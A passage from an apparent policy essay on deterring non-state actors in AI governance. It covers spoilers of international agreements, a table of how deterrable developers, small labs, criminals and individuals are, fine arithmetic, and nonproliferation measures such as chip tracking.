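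Now suppose the moderates are known to be weak, so that extremists succeed 70 percent of the time even when the moderates try to stop them. The same attack lowers the estimate only to 67 percent, and the agreement survives. Extremists are therefore most dangerous to an agreement when the other side believes the moderates could have stopped them.

Trager and Zagorcheva mention that extremists may also want retaliation to drive moderates to their side. A government can avoid helping spoilers by punishing only those responsible and by agreeing with its partners in advance how to investigate an attack. Both take time, and a government under public pressure may be unwilling to wait.

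The same problem could arise in an agreement between the United States and China to restrain AI. A criminal group or an unauthorised laboratory in one country might start a banned training run, and the other government might mistake the run for official cheating. If that government responded by restarting its own programme, the agreement would end because of a group that was never party to it.

### Which AI actors a threat can reach

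The table applies the five conditions to four kinds of non-state actor that might misuse AI or break rules on its development.

| Actor | What makes it possible to deter | What makes it difficult | Other ways to restrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Known location, valuable assets, control over staff, future profits | May expect a decisive lead soon | Independent evaluators inside the company |
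| Small laboratory betting on a breakthrough | Known location, control over staff | Few assets and a short horizon | Limits on computing power, personal liability for its owners |
| Criminal group with a stolen model | Interest in future profits | Hidden, and expects prosecution anyway | Better security at developers, pressure on its suppliers |
| Individual with an openly released model | Often has a job, family and freedom to lose | Hard to identify before an attack | Testing before release, protection of likely targets |

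A large developer meets the conditions about as well as many governments do. Current fines may be too small to deter it, but larger ones could.

A small laboratory can be much harder to deter because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose it has $50 million in assets and a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough worth $10 billion. If skipping a safety test raises that chance to 6 percent, the expected gain is $100 million. Even a guaranteed fine could take at most $50 million from a laboratory that had not yet succeeded, and it will probably lose those assets anyway.

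A larger fine, above about $1.7 billion, could still deter the laboratory if the government collected it after a success, when the laboratory could afford it. But if the breakthrough gave its owners a decisive advantage, the government might no longer be able to collect. Controls that apply before training, such as requiring a licence to rent large amounts of computing power, don't depend on how much a laboratory has to lose.

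Threats are weakest against someone who already has a copy of a dangerous model and has nothing to lose. A developer can't recall an openly released model after others have downloaded it, and a thief can copy a stolen one. Many people who would like to misuse such a model probably fear prison, so ordinary criminal law still deters some of them. But the law can't be the only protection if one attack could do catastrophic harm.

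### Deterrence for states, nonproliferation for rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that proposed threatening rival states' AI projects with sabotage, instead recommends keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and other rogue actors, because threats of retaliation may not restrain them. It calls for tracking advanced chips to prevent smuggling, protecting models from theft, and building in safeguards that stop models from helping users make weapons. It argues that rival powers would share an interest in this, as they do in keeping nuclear material from terrorists.

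The evidence on terrorism supports this caution about groups that are hidden and highly motivated. Punishing them has often failed or backfired, and the clearest British success was an operation that took away territory. But whether an actor is a state only roughly predicts whether it can be deterred. The MILF, a non-state group, changed its conduct in response to threats and offers, while the Taliban government did not give in. A large developer is also easier to threaten than a government that has lost control of its territory.

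Nonproliferation also depends on deterrence, because chip sellers, cloud providers and developers have to follow the rules. They are much easier to deter than the people they might supply, since each sale matters little to them. Suppose a cloud provider earns $10,000 from a suspicious customer and authorities trace one such sale in 50. Taking back the money and adding a $490,000 penalty would wipe out the expected profit. Deterring a terrorist who valued the same computing power at $10 million would take a penalty a thousand times as large.

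This works only while rogue actors need those suppliers. Making nuclear material takes large facilities, but anyone with access to a model can copy it, and a few chips are enough to run even a frontier model. As training becomes cheaper, more people will also be able to build a dangerous model without a large supplier. Nonproliferation is therefore more promising for the most advanced models than for capabilities that have already spread. Against those capabilities, societies will depend more on protecting likely targets.

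Governments could also avoid punishment by acting through criminals. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to others. Carrying out such a threat requires knowing where a weapon came from. Investigators might be able to tell which company trained a stolen AI model, but not which government gave it to the group that used it.
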